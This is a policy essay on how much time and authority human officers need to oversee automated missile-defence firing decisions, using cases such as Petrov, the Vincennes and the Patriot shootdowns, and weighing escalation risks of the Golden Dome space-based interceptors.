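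Petrov said he had no time to think about whether he might start a world war. "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was," he recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). His training had led him to expect an all-out American attack, so five missiles seemed too few. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, 'The Man Who Saved the World,' Dies at 77* (2017), he spent several minutes on the decision, treated the warning as false and checked for a malfunction. The National Security Archive recounts that he could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed but had not.

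Petrov had an idea of how a nuclear war would probably start, which the computer lacked, but he took minutes to apply it. He spent half of the first thirty seconds after the first siren in shock, and by the end of them he may have known of only one missile. His best argument is also simple enough to program as a rule that treats a handful of missiles as a false alarm. That would be a bad rule for Golden Dome, whose first capability is supposed to stop small attacks.

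Petrov's estimate of 50/50 odds was a very good reason not to encourage nuclear retaliation, but it would be a poor reason to hold back an interceptor, and an officer with the same doubts could reasonably have approved the shot. By the earlier calculation of the firing threshold, a 50 per cent chance of an attack justifies firing unless a mistaken shot has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of starting a nuclear war.

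### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. About three minutes later one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship then turned so hard at 30 knots that books fell off the desks in the control room. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the airliner's seven minutes in the air from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

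The radar detected the airliner at 06:47 GMT, 47 nautical miles away. Its transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with an identifying code, sent its assigned civilian code throughout. At about 06:50 an operator also saw a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The operator's equipment was still set to the range of the airfield at Bandar Abbas, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced a possible F-14, and the crew kept calling it that. A minute later someone jumped up and suggested that it might be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

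Rogers refused his air-defence officer's request to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. Over the next minute and a half, the information reaching him became worse. A petty officer repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although the ship's computers recorded a steady climb past 12,000 feet. The air-defence officer passed on the reports without checking the console readout directly in front of him. Rogers gave the order at 06:54, with the aircraft about ten miles away, and two missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

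Rogers had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds, but General George Crist estimated that he had less than a minute to make the final decision. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, looked at the same track at 06:53 and judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading straight for his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. Crist thought the false altitude reports might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they were decisive.

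The Vincennes is closer to an example of too little faith in machines, though people sometimes use it as an example of too much. The sensors were right about the altitude, but the crew believed each other instead. Waiting gave them time to become more convinced of their mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery mistakenly trusted their computer and shot down a British Tornado that was about to land in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew checked for a transponder reply and got none, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning the airmen. The track met the computer's criteria and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, so they did.

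According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the missile battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could not see the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

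The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is a good argument for waiting, but not necessarily for a human decision, since a timer that delayed the launch by a few seconds might also have saved the aircraft. In a boost-phase defence, some of the benefit of a pause would also come from a better estimate of the attacking missile's path, and software could wait for that without a person's involvement.

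Accounts disagree on the timing. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, gives three minutes from the wrong classification to the Tornado's destruction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The ministry's figure of a minute for the decision is better supported, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. That minute fits within The Cove's three minutes but not within ten seconds.

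On 2 April another Patriot shootdown killed Nathan White, the pilot of an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The AI Incident Database, which holds a copy of The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists this as a misclassification followed by human approval to fire. The defence analyst Paul Scharre gives a more troubling account in *Army of None* (2018), in which an officer ordered the launchers made ready and the battery then fired because it was in automatic mode. If Scharre is right, the officer in effect ordered a shot while meaning only to prepare for one.

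### A correct decision in under a minute

On 25 February 1991, radar operators on the British destroyer Gloucester saw a fast contact leave the Kuwaiti coast 21 miles away. An allied battleship, the Missouri, was nearby, and American aircraft often returned from the same direction. In less than a minute the crew identified the contact as a Silkworm anti-ship missile and fired two missiles, which destroyed it, according to the official dispatch in The Gazette.

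Michael Riley, the officer who recognised the missile, thought it was moving faster than the returning aircraft. But experts who replayed the radar tapes could not see how anyone could have measured its speed so quickly. They eventually worked out that the missile flew lower than the aircraft, so it stayed hidden in the radar clutter over land for longer and first appeared further out to sea (Connors, *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*). Riley had watched so many aircraft return that the missile looked wrong to him, although he misunderstood why.

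Defense Media Network gives a less impressive account, in which information went back and forth for nearly a minute before it reached the Gloucester, and the missile was seconds from its target when the ship destroyed it. We also hear about Riley's instinct because he was right. If it had led him to shoot down an American aircraft, the Gloucester would be another warning about hasty decisions. Still, the automatic weapons nearby did no better. The Missouri's guns did not fire, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, and a frigate's automatic gun hit the Missouri by mistake during the same attack.

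| Decision | Time available | What the person could add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Several minutes | How a nuclear attack would probably begin | Rejected a false alarm |
| Vincennes | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Warnings of Iranian attacks, which made a fighter seem likely | Destroyed an airliner |
| Patriot and Tornado | About a minute | Almost nothing | Destroyed a friendly aircraft |
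| Gloucester | Less than a minute | How friendly aircraft normally looked on radar | Destroyed a real missile |

The best decision made in under a minute was Riley's, and he knew what ordinary traffic looked like. Boost-phase officers could gain similar experience, because they would see hundreds of space launches a year. They would have no comparable experience of attacks, but Riley didn't need much experience of Silkworms to notice that one contact was unlike the others.

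### What experiments show about checking a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without properly checking it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to monitor. Half of them also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer missed an event, the students using it noticed the event only about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, they followed it about two times in three, even though they knew the gauges were always right.

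Experience did not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots who faced the warning shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting evidence that had not existed. Neither experiment involved weapons or a nuclear crisis, so the percentages do not apply directly to missile defence. But the pilots could at least check other instruments, while an officer in a boost-phase defence might have only a summary written by the software that raised the alarm.

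Research on automated cars deals more directly with time. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road and estimate their relative speeds. Watching for longer than about 7 to 12 seconds did not help people place the cars more accurately, but their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

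The simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared people who drove throughout with people who took over from an automated system 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached a possible hazard. Those who took over needed about 8 seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who drove throughout. In a similar experiment, 50 people played a game on a tablet until the car alerted them. Those with 4 seconds' warning looked at 29 per cent of the hidden hazards, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47 per cent.

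Averages also hide slow individuals. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes an experiment in which 26 people took back control at 70 miles an hour in ordinary motorway conditions. The quickest took about 2 seconds and the slowest more than 25, and a distracting task made people slower. They faced no emergency, so these times would overstate how long people take to respond to an alarm. But a designer who allows 30 seconds has to plan for slow officers as well as typical ones.

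### Whether five seconds is enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation chose five seconds largely because of this driving research. The group reads it as showing that people gain almost no useful awareness in under three seconds and that the benefit of more time shrinks after about seven, and five is midway between them. This reasonably summarises how quickly drivers learn where nearby cars are, but drivers take much longer to judge speeds, and judging where a rocket is going seems more like judging speed.

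Drivers are only a rough guide to what an officer could do in the same time. A driver playing a game has to look up and work out the whole scene, whereas an officer on duty may already be watching the screen and know which launches to expect. Five seconds could therefore be more useful to the officer. But drivers see the road directly and have usually spent years learning what other cars do. They also keep steering after they take over, so they can correct a poor first reaction. An officer who approves an interceptor cannot correct a mistake unless the interceptor can take an order to turn away.

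The group's argument for an upper limit is weaker. The group cites combat research in which a delay of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder to identify friends and enemies. The difficulty came from outdated information. Someone who spends ten seconds looking at current information doesn't have that problem, so this research cannot show that ten seconds of thought would be too long.

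The group acknowledges that five seconds might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown and presents its minimum only as a starting point. It also exempts defences against incoming weapons, so it does not claim that five seconds would work for missile defence. In a boost-phase defence, five seconds would probably let an alert officer recognise a launch announced beforehand or remember that a test was running, but Petrov would still have been in shock after that time.

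Thirty seconds would allow an officer a few prepared checks, such as whether a different kind of sensor had detected the same thing. A minute would give the officer as long as the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado. Neither would have been enough in June 1980, when NORAD took about three minutes to report that no sensor had detected a launch. If the officer has nothing independent to check, a pause of any length adds only a record of consent.

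### Information, a safe default and authority to refuse

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers who worry about an algorithm often just add a person, without asking whether the two will work well together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person might be there to correct errors, slow a process down, take responsibility or merely be present, and each role needs a different design. Villar warns in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a person who approves a target already selected by software may provide only "nominal input", because the software has removed the context needed to judge the target.

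To correct errors, an officer most needs information that the software lacks. In a boost-phase defence, much of this would exist before the launch. Officials might know that Russia had announced a satellite launch, that talks had just succeeded or that engineers were testing the warning system. They could give these facts to the officer, but they could also use them to change the firing rule or disarm the defence. Very little new information would arrive during the 30 seconds. The most likely useful addition is a reading from a separate sensor with its own computer and display, so that one fault could not produce both the alarm and its confirmation.

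An imperfect check can still be worth having. In the earlier example, the software raised about 50 false alarms for each real one. Suppose that an officer stops 40 of the 50, but also refuses to fire at one attacking missile in 20. If each missile let through kills a million people, these refusals cause an average of 50,000 deaths per attacking missile. The officer does more good than harm if a mistaken firing causes more than 1,250 deaths on average, equivalent to about a 1 in 80,000 chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people. If the officer stops only two of the 50, that chance must be above about 1 in 4,000 for the check to do more good than harm.

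These invented figures leave out the harm the pause could do and may overstate how much the officer helps. They treat each refusal as a separate judgement, but an officer who sees only the software's conclusions will tend to miss the same false alarms repeatedly. Adding more people does not necessarily help. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the false report of a descent, and Crowe was not sure that they had reached that view independently.

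The second requirement is a safe default if no answer comes. A boost-phase defence could easily have one, with the interceptor staying where it is unless an officer approves firing. But this default only protects against mistaken firing, and if the officer froze during a real attack, a city might be lost. Petrov's position was different, because the Soviet Union could still retaliate after the first warheads landed. Firing by default at a salvo would reduce the risk of losing a city, but the system would then also fire if the officer didn't respond during a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1980.

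The officer also needs authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. By contrast, when the frigate Stark failed to defend itself against two Iraqi missiles in 1987 and 37 of its crew were killed, the captain lost his command and received a reprimand.

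There are good reasons to be lenient towards people who act on bad information in combat. But an officer who knows these cases will see that firing by mistake is likely to be forgiven, while failing to fire is not. The Pentagon could promise to protect an officer who wrongly refused a shot, but it would be unlikely to keep that promise if an American city were destroyed. Authority to refuse may therefore be the hardest of these things for a boost-phase defence to provide.

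Being able to call off an interceptor in flight would ease the problem of time and, to some extent, the problem of authority. The officer could let the interceptor leave without committing to a hit, and would have about 110 seconds after the first firing solution instead of 30. That is still less time than Rogers had, but it would be long enough to see whether the rocket turned away from North America. The option would not give the officer an independent source of information.

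### Whether people would do more good by writing the rules

Supporters of advance authorisation can reasonably reply that if an officer can add so little during a launch, people should spend their effort on the rules, the sensors and the tests. The Space Review says that at machine speed, "governance is whatever was specified before the crisis". Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, count "upstream design authority" as a form of meaningful human involvement, provided that people can understand and challenge what the system does.

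The Tornado case suggests that changes made beforehand may help more than extra time to decide. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Someone could have changed the criteria, the training and the aircraft's route past the battery months before the war. The recommendations in the ministry's published summary do not include more time to decide. On the Vincennes, the large displays could not show altitude as it changed. Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which might have helped Rogers more than another 30 seconds of shouted reports.

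But people who write rules also make mistakes, and they make them without seeing the launch. Soviet engineers had months to think about the design of satellites that still mistook sunlight for missiles, and Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false within minutes. A person may also notice that something is odd without being able to say what, as Riley did.

The Pentagon could test how often officers notice false alarms by inserting both false alarms and simulated attacks into exercises, with the weapons locked, and counting how often officers approved firing in each case when given 5, 30 or 60 seconds. The Space Review recommends that military software record its observations, its confidence level, the options it evaluated and the model version. Engineers could use those records to check whether officers' refusals caught real errors, and write rules to catch the errors that recur. If officers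 approved firing on nearly every false alarm even with a minute to decide, buying satellites to give them that minute would be a waste of money.

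## Whether a defence gives national leaders more time or less

Supporters of missile defence can reply that the president's time to decide whether to fire nuclear missiles matters more than an officer's 30 seconds, because the president's decision is much graver. If an automatic system destroyed a lone missile three minutes after launch, the president would have no lost city to avenge and could spend days finding out what had happened. Critics answer that the other side's leaders would have less time, because fear of the defence would push them to act sooner.

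Much of this argument concerns launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Governments keep the option because missiles in silos are fixed targets, and a country that waits may lose most of them. Detecting an attack, confirming it and carrying out an order take up much of a missile's half-hour flight, so a president might have ten minutes or less to decide. According to American policy documents, the United States can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear policy has listed reliable data on incoming missiles as grounds for using nuclear weapons. China traditionally planned to absorb an attack before retaliating.

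### Why a shield might let a president wait

Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative, made the supporters' case at Harvard in 1986. Gerber's *`Star Wars' Termed Possible in 1990s* reports that Abrahamson called the nuclear balance inherently unstable because it depended on retaliation, and said that it was far better to be hit by one missile than by 8,000. A George C. Marshall Institute pamphlet of 1985, which a White House aide kept on file, argued that even an imperfect defence could help. If it stopped 80 per cent of Soviet warheads, most American missiles would survive, along with "the chain of command, beginning with the President". Soviet leaders would then have no reason to attack, and a president who could still retaliate would have less reason to hurry.

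The effect depends heavily on the size of the defence. Suppose that Russia aims two warheads at each of America's 400 missile silos, and that each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. Without a defence, about 16 silos survive. With a defence that stops 80 per cent of the warheads, about 282 survive, and a president could risk waiting. But the constellation that the Congressional Budget Office priced could attack only ten missiles at once. If it stopped ten missiles carrying ten warheads each, about 36 silos would survive, too few to justify changing the plan.

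American submarines at sea already give a president a better reason to wait, because an attacker cannot find them. Senator Angus King asked in April why the country suddenly needed a shield when deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union without one. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, answered in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026) that the country now faces several nuclear rivals, and that stability cannot rest on leaving American society open to attack. He said Golden Dome should stop accidental, unauthorised, rogue, decapitation and coercive attacks.

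Those are mostly small attacks, and the claim that a defence gives leaders more time is much stronger for small attacks. A decapitation attack tries to kill a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. A missile from a submarine near the coast might reach Washington in about ten minutes, so a president who fears one has to decide quickly or let somebody else decide. The Arms Control Association reported that in September General Guetlein gave priority to countering "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Peters claims more generally that missile defence gives senior leaders "the time and options they need", and a Heritage Foundation paper of March 2026 adds that an enemy who expects the shield to blunt an attack is less likely to escalate.

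However, the 2028 capability would rely mostly on existing equipment, so any time it gave the president would come largely from ground-based defences. An Atlantic Council proposal would go further in that direction and defend only targets whose loss would be exceptionally escalatory, such as national leaders, early-warning sites and submarine ports. That could protect a president's time to decide without putting weapons over other countries' missile fields.

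### What the other side loses

Opponents of the Strategic Defense Initiative argued that Soviet leaders might attack first, out of fear that the United States felt safe enough to use its nuclear weapons. Even a small, imperfect defence could cause this fear, because it might stop the few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike.

*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the American think tank CSIS, models an American strike on China's silos and estimates that no more than two or three missiles would survive, even if China filled its new silo fields with missiles already carrying warheads. The Congressional Budget Office's constellation could take two shots at each surviving missile. If each shot had an independent 80 per cent chance of working, the chance of stopping three surviving missiles would be about 88 per cent.

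A Chinese leader who believed those figures would want to launch the silo missiles before American warheads arrived. CSIS notes that China has only three early-warning satellites, so the leader would have little evidence on which to base that decision. But the model leaves out China's mobile missiles and submarines, some of which would probably survive. China could also respond by building more of these, which would let its leaders wait before launching, as American submarines allow a president to do.

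*Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) explains why reassurance from Washington has little effect. American officials describe limiting the damage from an enemy's retaliation as a sensible aim, but in Beijing it looks like preparation to fight and win a nuclear war, because the retaliation would follow an American attack. Berkowitz says that Russian and Chinese objections "are not really about preserving strategic stability" and are meant to keep America open to coercion. He has a point about double standards, since both countries build missile defences of their own, but governments can exaggerate a fear for advantage and still act on it.

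### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter, the partly automated Soviet command system, was designed to retaliate after the country's leaders were dead. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their accounts, the system worked in roughly these steps.

1. Senior leaders switched the system on in a crisis, which gave permission to retaliate in advance.
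2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. If there were explosions, the system checked its links to the General Staff. If these still worked, it held back, since the leaders could give their own orders.
4. If the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads.
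6. The rockets flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

People therefore had to act twice, once to arm the system and once in the bunker. According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The officers in the bunker could refuse, but if the conditions were met and no word came from Moscow, their training may have left them little choice.

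The American programme cannot have caused Perimeter. Design work began in 1974 and flight tests in 1979, four years before Reagan's speech. Soviet planners mainly feared that accurate American missiles would kill the leadership within minutes, and this fear grew when the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. Reagan's programme may have helped the engineers keep their funding before Perimeter went on duty in 1985, but that would be a small influence on a project already close to completion.

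Launch on warning and automatic retaliation differ in how they affect the time leaders have to decide, but critics often group them together when predicting that a shield will push opponents towards one or the other. Yarynich argued that Perimeter gave leaders more time. A Soviet leader who received an unclear warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and Moscow was destroyed. But the system also created a new risk that an accidental explosion and a broken cable might together look like a war.

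Russian officials have said that the system is still in use. A boost-phase defence could threaten it directly, because an attacker who shot down a few command rockets might stop the launch order from reaching hundreds of missiles. If Russian leaders doubted that the rockets would get through, they would have a stronger reason to go back to launching on warning. This danger is more specific than the general fear of a shield, but it need not arise, since Russia could respond with more command rockets or other radio links.

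### Who gains by shooting first at satellites

Armed satellites are also targets. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory where Brilliant Pebbles began, which found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended pebbles at about a fortieth of the pebbles' cost. The anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those weapons.

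An attacker could open a gap in the constellation by destroying a small part of it. Lamb and colleagues calculated that stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles would take 16,000 interceptors, but only ten to twenty of these would be within reach of the launch site at any moment. A fast rocket could reach them, 300 kilometres up, in about two minutes. By shooting first, the attacker could choose when and where to open the gap, then immediately launch its missiles through it. But the attack would also warn the Americans that missiles were probably coming, which might deter an attacker who needs surprise.

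When two sides both have armed satellites, the advantage of shooting first depends on how many interceptors each satellite carries. If each side has 1,000 satellites with one interceptor each, and one side fires 500 interceptors that hit 80 per cent of the time, it destroys 400 satellites. It then has 500 interceptors left against the other side's 600, so shooting first has left it worse off. The Marshall Institute's 1985 plan put 150 interceptors on each of 100 satellites, so one hit could have destroyed 150 interceptors, and shooting first would have been very tempting. Spreading interceptors across more satellites, as Brilliant Pebbles did, removes much of that temptation, though a cheap ground-based weapon can restore it.

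Designers may also want satellites to defend themselves. The Marshall Institute pamphlet discusses space mines, small satellites that would follow an American one and explode on command. Air drag slows satellites by different amounts, so a mine has to fire its engine now and then to keep up, and the flame reveals it. The American satellites would then shoot it if it came too close.

An object that follows a satellite approaches slowly, which leaves time to ask a person whether to fire. An object on a crossing orbit can approach at 10 kilometres a second and cover the last 200 kilometres in 20 seconds, which is less time than is usually allowed for a decision about a rising missile. The 1987 law on boost-phase defences probably does not apply to shooting at an approaching satellite. Satellites in the constellation could therefore start firing automatically to protect themselves, even if Congress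 enforced the law strictly.

### Two automatic defences and one mistake

Suppose that in the 2030s the United States and China both have armed satellite constellations with automatic self-defence, and that a crisis over Taiwan has led both governments to switch them on. A Chinese rocket lifts off carrying a communications satellite, and the American software misidentifies the rocket as a missile.

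At 45 seconds two American interceptors light their engines. Chinese software detects two plumes but cannot yet determine whether they are heading for the rocket or for Chinese satellites, the nearest of which are 300 kilometres away, a distance an interceptor could cover in about 95 seconds. If the software waits a minute, it will detect the interceptors diving towards the atmosphere, but by then it may be too late to protect a satellite. It fires at the American satellites nearby, and their software detects the plumes and fires back. When an interceptor hits the rocket, less than three minutes after lift-off, the two systems may already have exchanged several rounds of fire without either president having heard about the first.

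Whether the exchange stops by itself depends on how strongly each side replies. Let a be the average number of Chinese shots that each American shot provokes, and b the number of American shots that each Chinese one provokes. If a × b is less than 1, the exchange dies out, and two mistaken shots lead to an average total of

2 × (1 + a) ÷ (1 − a × b).

If a is 2 and b is a quarter, the total is 12. If both are 1 or more, the firing continues until one side has nothing left within reach. A country that designs its system for restraint, for instance to fire only at objects on a collision course, can therefore end an exchange that the other would have continued. But neither country would know the other's number, and a change in software settings could raise it overnight.

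No nuclear weapon has gone off at this point, and the leaders still have the minutes a missile takes to arrive. But they would start with bad information. The Americans would have lost satellites over China, which would look like an attempt to open a gap for missiles. The Chinese would have lost a rocket and several satellites, which would look like the start of a first strike.

A mild comparison is the fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive them down by about 9 per cent in a day, most of it within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's computers paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. No exchange could order two hostile constellations to pause, so each government would have to build a pause into its own system and hope that the other had done the same. Hayes (2026), in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile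 EW and NC3*, summarises American procedures for avoiding and handling errors in missile warning, and calls sharing them between nuclear states a minimum starting point. It would be natural for those states to share their rules for self-defence in orbit too.

### What Russia and China have said and done

Russia and China have criticised Golden Dome since it began. In May 2025 their joint statement called it deeply destabilising, although later that month the Kremlin's spokesman called it America's sovereign affair and a reason to resume talks. At the United Nations in October 2026, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov said that the project would let the United States use or threaten force in, from or against space, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.ru (2026). President Trump said on 1 December that the United States was testing weapons in space. Three days later the Russian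 foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that such steps were bringing the world closer to "a dangerous point of no return", as RIA Novosti (2026) reported.

China's language has been calmer. In June, a defence ministry spokesman said that China would never use nuclear weapons first and kept its forces at the minimum it needed (Xinhua, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable*, 2026). After reports of its October weapon test in orbit, China repeated that it was committed to the peaceful use of space (Wilkins, *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space*, 2026).

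The two governments' weapons are better evidence of what they expect than their statements, which are easy to make. Most of the weapons cited as responses to Golden Dome are older than the programme.

| Weapon | Status | Relation to Golden Dome |
|---|---|---|
| Peresvet, a Russian laser for blinding satellites | In service with at least five missile divisions by 2019 | Too early to be a response |
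| Burevestnik, a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile | Russia claimed a successful test in October 2025 | Putin announced it in 2018 |
| Sarmat, a heavy Russian missile | Second successful test in May 2026, with deployment promised this year | Development began long before |
| A Russian nuclear weapon for use in orbit | American officials describe a programme, and no launch is publicly known | They first spoke of it in 2024 |
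| New Chinese missile silos | Under construction by 2021 | Too early to be a response |
| A Chinese submarine-launched long-range missile | Test on 6 July 2026 | Unclear |
| A Chinese weapon fired from orbit | Test in October 2026 | Unclear, though the work probably began earlier |

Some of these weapons are probably a response to American missile defence in general, since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty more than twenty years ago. *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition* (Facini and Stewart, 2025) describes the Burevestnik as built to get around American defences. But Golden Dome, which is unfinished, can hardly have caused weapons that predate it.

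The orbital nuclear weapon would matter most for an armed constellation because one explosion could disable satellites over a large area. General Stephen Whiting, who heads US Space Command, called it "incredibly destructive and indiscriminate" in an article from Joint Base San Antonio. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported that Zakharova rejected Western reports that Russia planned to launch such a weapon in early December, and that she accused Washington of using those reports to justify Golden Dome.

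After the Chinese submarine test, the United States complained that China had not notified every country concerned and had given the others at most two hours' notice, while China called its notice a gesture of goodwill, according to CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). Two hours is long enough for an officer to set an automatic defence not to fire at a particular launch, if the officer trusts the notice. A rule limited to known launch sites would not help, though, because a submarine can fire from almost anywhere.

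### Evidence that could decide between the claims

The longest test so far is in Moscow, where the Soviet Union began operating a missile defence in the 1970s and Russia still has one. Soviet leaders still built Perimeter and prepared to launch on warning, though they should have felt less need for either if defending the leadership were enough to let it wait. Their opponents mostly responded with more or better warheads. Britain, for example, spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system of decoys and hardened warheads meant to reach Moscow. This counts somewhat against both claims, but Moscow's defence was small and used ground-based interceptors that could not threaten missiles as they left their silos.

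The American record is similar. The United States has had interceptors in Alaska and California since 2004, 44 of them by Peters' count, and has kept the option of launching under attack. Those interceptors were meant only for North Korean missiles, so they gave a president little reason to change plans for Russia. A larger defence such as Golden Dome would be a fairer test. If the Pentagon removed launch under attack from its plans after Golden Dome entered service, or gave presidents longer to decide, that would be strong evidence that supporters are right. No official appears to have promised either change.

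China would be the most useful place to look for evidence of the critics' claim, because its nuclear practices are changing and satellites can photograph some of them. More early-warning satellites, warheads kept on missiles in peacetime and exercises in launching before impact would all suggest that its leaders had less time to decide. In February, Zhao gave a seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security on what a Chinese move to launch under attack would involve, including its problems with geography and new technology. But American officials were already reporting Chinese steps in that direction several years before Golden Dome, so the steps alone would be weak evidence for the claim. Researchers would need to see them speed up after the United States began putting interceptors into orbit, and slow down or stop if Congress cancelled the constellation.
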